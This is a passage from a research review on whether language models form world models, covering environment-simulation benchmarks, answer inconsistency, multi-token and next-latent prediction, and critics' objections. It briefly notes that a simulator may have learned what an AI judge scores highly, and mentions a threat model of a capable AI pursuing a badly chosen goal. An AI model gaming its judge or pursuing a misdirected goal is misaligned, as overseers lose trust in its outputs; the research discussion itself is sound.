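Asking a model to simulate an environment tests its predictions over many steps. In *From Word to World*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) had models read an agent's actions and write what would happen next. They compared Claude Sonnet 4.5, given three examples in the prompt, with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model fine-tuned on tens of thousands of recorded interactions.

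They also let seven models act as agents inside the fine-tuned simulator, then replayed the same actions in the real environment. The last column shows the success rate of these replays divided by the agents' success rate when they acted in the real environment from the start.

| Environment | Claude, exact next state | Fine-tuned Qwen, exact next state | Replayed success / real success |
|---|---|---|---|
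| ALFWorld, household tasks | 77% | 99.9% | 0.96 |
| SciWorld, science experiments | 73% | 98.6% | 0.91 |
| TextWorld, text adventures | 49% | 70.6% | 0.92 |
| WebShop, online shopping | 57% | 79.1% | 0.67 |

The fine-tuned model could therefore simulate environments that have fixed rules well enough for long sequences of actions to work in the real environments. The ratio is an imperfect measure because it compares total success rates, even if an agent succeeds at different tasks each time. The simulator also received a full description of the starting state in ALFWorld and SciWorld.

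In WebShop, the model had to invent search results it could not have known. When Li, Wang and colleagues supplied real search results at the start, the ratio for GPT-4o rose from 0.56 to nearly 1. Much of the drift therefore came from missing information, the kind of gap Corielli describes, rather than from losing track of earlier events.

The variety of the training data mattered here, as it probably did for the taxi networks. A SciWorld simulator trained only on GPT-4o's actions worked poorly for the weaker GPT-4o-mini, with a ratio of 0.49. Training on the same number of interactions from four different agents raised the ratio to 0.81. Model size mattered less in simple worlds, where a model with 1.5 billion parameters already did well, than in shopping and using software tools.

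The Qwen Team's *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) tested how well newer models predict the output of seven kinds of environment, including command lines, phones and web searches. An AI judge compared each prediction with the real output and scored it from 0 to 100. Among models without special training, GPT-5.4 had the highest average, 58.25. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 56.59, slightly less than the older Opus 4.6 at 57.80. No model scored above 38 on web searches, where much of the answer depends on what is currently online.

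Training a model for simulation helped more than making it about ten times larger. This training raised the score of a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model from 47.73 to 56.39, while a 397-billion-parameter model without this training scored 54.74. In a separate experiment, reinforcement learning on command lines alone improved predictions in three other environments by 5 to 12 points. Some of what the model learned therefore seems to apply to software in general, although it may also have learned what kind of answer the judge scores highly.

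### The same request, three times

In *Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning*, Djaffal, Jamal and colleagues (2026) had five language models write down their world models of nine small games. The models turned a description of each game into formal lists of players, states, actions and probabilities. Each model received the same request three times per game, with reasoning switched off and the randomness setting at zero, although online services do not guarantee identical output even at zero.

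Of the 135 formal models, 134 passed a strict check that they would run and were internally consistent, but only 28 matched the researchers' reference. All three attempts matched it for only 4 of the 45 pairs of language model and game. The three attempts agreed with one another for 15 pairs, but in most of those they differed from the reference.

A formal model can differ from the reference and still be correct, because people can describe the same game in more or less detail. But some differences were clear mistakes. In a bidding game, Claude Opus 5 added bids that the task had ruled out, and its formal model grew to 101 states. Opus 5 also had the lowest average agreement with the references, 0.17 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.47 for the much older Llama 3.3. A more capable model was therefore not necessarily more faithful to the description. The results might be quite different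 with reasoning turned on.

Djaffal and colleagues also changed only the country in a description of a workplace dispute. Llama produced a world with 8 states when the dispute was set in India and one with 16 when it was set in the United States. They generated only one answer for each version, this time with the randomness setting well above zero, so ordinary variation between answers could explain the difference.

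### Does inconsistency shrink as models grow?

Repeated answers to one question can reveal two kinds of error. A model that always gives the same wrong answer has a bias, whereas one whose answers vary has variance. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, add up both over all the questions in a test and define error-incoherence as the share of the total error that comes from variance:

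error = bias² + variance

error-incoherence = variance / error

A model's error-incoherence can rise simply because the model has become more accurate. Suppose a question has two options and we score each answer by its squared error. Error-incoherence then equals the share of correct answers, so it is 0 for a model that is always wrong, 0.5 for one that is right half the time, and 0.9 for one that is right nine times in ten.

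Hägele and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters answer questions on science, general knowledge, programming and safety, most of them at least 30 times. Errors became more incoherent as the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Difficulty alone cannot explain this, because when the researchers split the answers to each science question by length, the longer half was considerably more incoherent, though about equally accurate.

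Model size had a mixed effect on coherence. Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors on general knowledge questions of every difficulty. On easy questions, inconsistency also made up a smaller share of the remaining error. On the hardest questions it made up a larger share, because variance fell more slowly than bias, though this trend was noisy. All these models date from 2025, and the results may not hold for later ones.

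One way to reduce inconsistency is to average several answers. With o4-mini, averaging the probabilities from E attempts divided the variance by about E and left the bias unchanged. Variance can even be useful when a program can recognise a correct attempt, which helps explain how current systems can prove difficult theorems without being consistent. Variance does more harm when an agent acts in the world, because the agent often can't undo a bad attempt.

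A model can give scattered answers and still have a coherent picture of the world. The random-walk taxi network contained an accurate map but went wrong when it lost track of its position. Scattered answers also do not rule out a consistently misdirected system. Hägele and colleagues expect advanced AI to fail more like an industrial accident than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal, but they accept that bias could dominate if developers trained a capable model towards a badly chosen goal.

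### When the training text gives the answer away

Some researchers blame the training objective. Gregor Bachmann and Vaishnavh Nagarajan argued in 2024 that reading the true text throughout training can keep a network from learning to plan. In their example, the network has to write the route from the centre of a star-shaped graph to the end of one of its arms. To choose the first point correctly, it must work out which arm leads to the goal. Every later point is easy during training, because the text already supplies the point before it and the network only has to look up the next. The network quickly learns this lookup, and little training signal is then left to help it learn to choose the right arm. When it has to write a route unaided, it picks an arm at random, so if there are five arms it is right about one time in five.

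A perfect predictor would not fail this way. Guessing among five arms gives a loss of ln 5, about 1.61 nats, on the first point, so a model can reach the lowest possible loss only by finding the right arm. The example therefore shows that training may not reach that loss, even when the right solution would achieve it.

Multi-token prediction is meant to fix this by training a network to predict several future tokens at each position. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) show in *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* that if two histories lead to the same token a few steps later, training on that token tends to pull their activations together, which can make the network treat them alike. But this can also create illegal shortcuts, which they call *structural hallucinations*. In a tiny model trained on the routes A → C → E and B → D → E, predicting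 two steps ahead strengthened the step from A to D, which never occurred in the data, because D also leads to E.

They then trained small transformers to find routes through graphs of 100 points. On random graphs, predicting four tokens instead of one raised the similarity of activations from 0.29 to 0.44 for routes with the same goal and the same next position. Similarity rose even more, from 0.11 to 0.30, for routes with the same goal but different next positions. The network merged situations that were alike, but also some it should have kept apart. The result was better on street maps, where similarity rose from 0.22 to 0.32 when the next position was the same and only from 0.09 to 0.12 when it differed.

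Zhong and colleagues propose an additional penalty that pushes the predicted future activations towards those the network later produces. The penalty widened the difference on street maps, to 0.38 and 0.15, but not on random graphs, where the figures were 0.46 and 0.34. They also report better recovery from disturbances on the Manhattan taxi data. Multi-token prediction is at least practical for large models, since it can use ordinary text. *From Tokens to States* notes that the developers of DeepSeek-V3, a large Chinese language model, adopted it.

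### Predicting the next internal state

Teoh and colleagues, whose taxi results came up earlier, train a transformer to predict its own next internal state. This method can also use ordinary text, and *From Tokens to States* reports that it improves planning and makes generation up to 3.3 times faster.

Wang, Cai and Hong (2026), in *One-Step Next-Latent Prediction Is Not a World Model*, criticise a related family of methods that learn only the average next state. In one of their examples, the next state is the square of the current one plus random noise with mean 0 and variance 1. If the state starts at 0, the average next state is also 0, so a model that feeds its own average back in predicts 0 again for the second step. But noise will have moved the actual state away from 0, and squaring it gives a positive number. The true average after two steps is 1. The model gets this wrong despite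 predicting the first step's average perfectly, because it discarded the spread of possible states.

Their second objection concerns memory. They trained networks on a point moving around a circle, with only one of its two coordinates visible. When predicting sixteen steps ahead, a network given only the current value had an error of 0.778, while one given the last eight values had an error of 0.056. Both were trained only on the next step, so the improvement came from having enough information to work out the hidden state, not from a longer prediction target.

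Both points are sound, but they apply only partly to language models, which can look back over a long context. Teoh and colleagues' method also keeps ordinary next-token prediction and tells the network which token came next before it predicts the following state, so much of the randomness is already resolved. The critique's experiments used simple artificial processes, so they don't show how much the method helps a large language model.

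### The public dispute

The deep learning pioneer Yann LeCun is the best-known advocate of changing the objective. As *From Tokens to States* summarises LeCun's 2022 position paper, language models predict words rather than states of the world, so they cannot plan by simulating the effects of their actions. LeCun proposes systems that predict an abstract representation of the next observation, given an action. The opinion paper replies that tokens are only a language model's input and output. Othello-GPT receives and produces moves, but represents the board in its activations.

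This counters the claim that token predictors cannot represent states, but it doesn't show that they can use those states to plan. The mathematical results of 2026 are better evidence of planning, although those results also depended on post-training and tools. LeCun's alternative also has the practical disadvantage of having less data to learn from. The paper estimates that there are about a billion examples that pair an observation with an action and its result, compared with some 10 trillion tokens of text.

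The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus stresses reliability. A language model can recite the rules of chess and still make an illegal move, whereas a simple program with an explicit board never does. Balogh and Jelasity's adversary forced such errors from chess networks that almost always played legally, which supports his criticism. The taxi network's errors did not mean that it lacked a map, but any map it had was unreliable in use. Marcus favours combining neural networks with explicit symbolic models. A language model paired with a program that checks its proofs is one such combination. If a language model has to write the explicit model itself, however, the results of Djaffal and colleagues suggest that someone still needs to check that model against the situation.

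Melanie Mitchell's objection is about abstraction. According to Li, Zhu and colleagues, Martha Lewis and Mitchell argued in 2024 that reasoning often fails even when a model has the necessary information, because its internal representations prevent it from reusing that information consistently. The best evidence for this kind of view is a model that solves a problem in one form but fails when the same structure is presented in another. GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 is strong counterevidence, since those games are designed to be unfamiliar. Mitchell could answer that we can't tell from a score which rules a system used to win, or whether it could apply them elsewhere.

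Those who count language models as world models often start from a broader definition. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) defines a world model as any learned representation that captures aspects of an environment's structure, state or dynamics and helps with understanding, prediction or decisions. Zhu's best argument is that ordinary text can train several abilities with a single objective. A model has to predict the effect of an action to continue "She dropped the glass and", infer a cause to continue "The glass was in pieces because", and choose an action to continue "To get the juice out of the orange, she". Critics can accept this argument and still object that the definition does not require coherence, since even the taxi network, which tracks position unreliably, has a world model by Zhu's standard.

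A 2025 proof by Richens and colleagues provides a stronger argument. As *Qwen-AgentWorld* describes it, any agent that can generalise across a sufficiently broad range of tasks must have learned a world model. This holds however the agent was built or trained, so it would apply to a language model too, but only if that model is first shown to generalise broadly and reliably enough.
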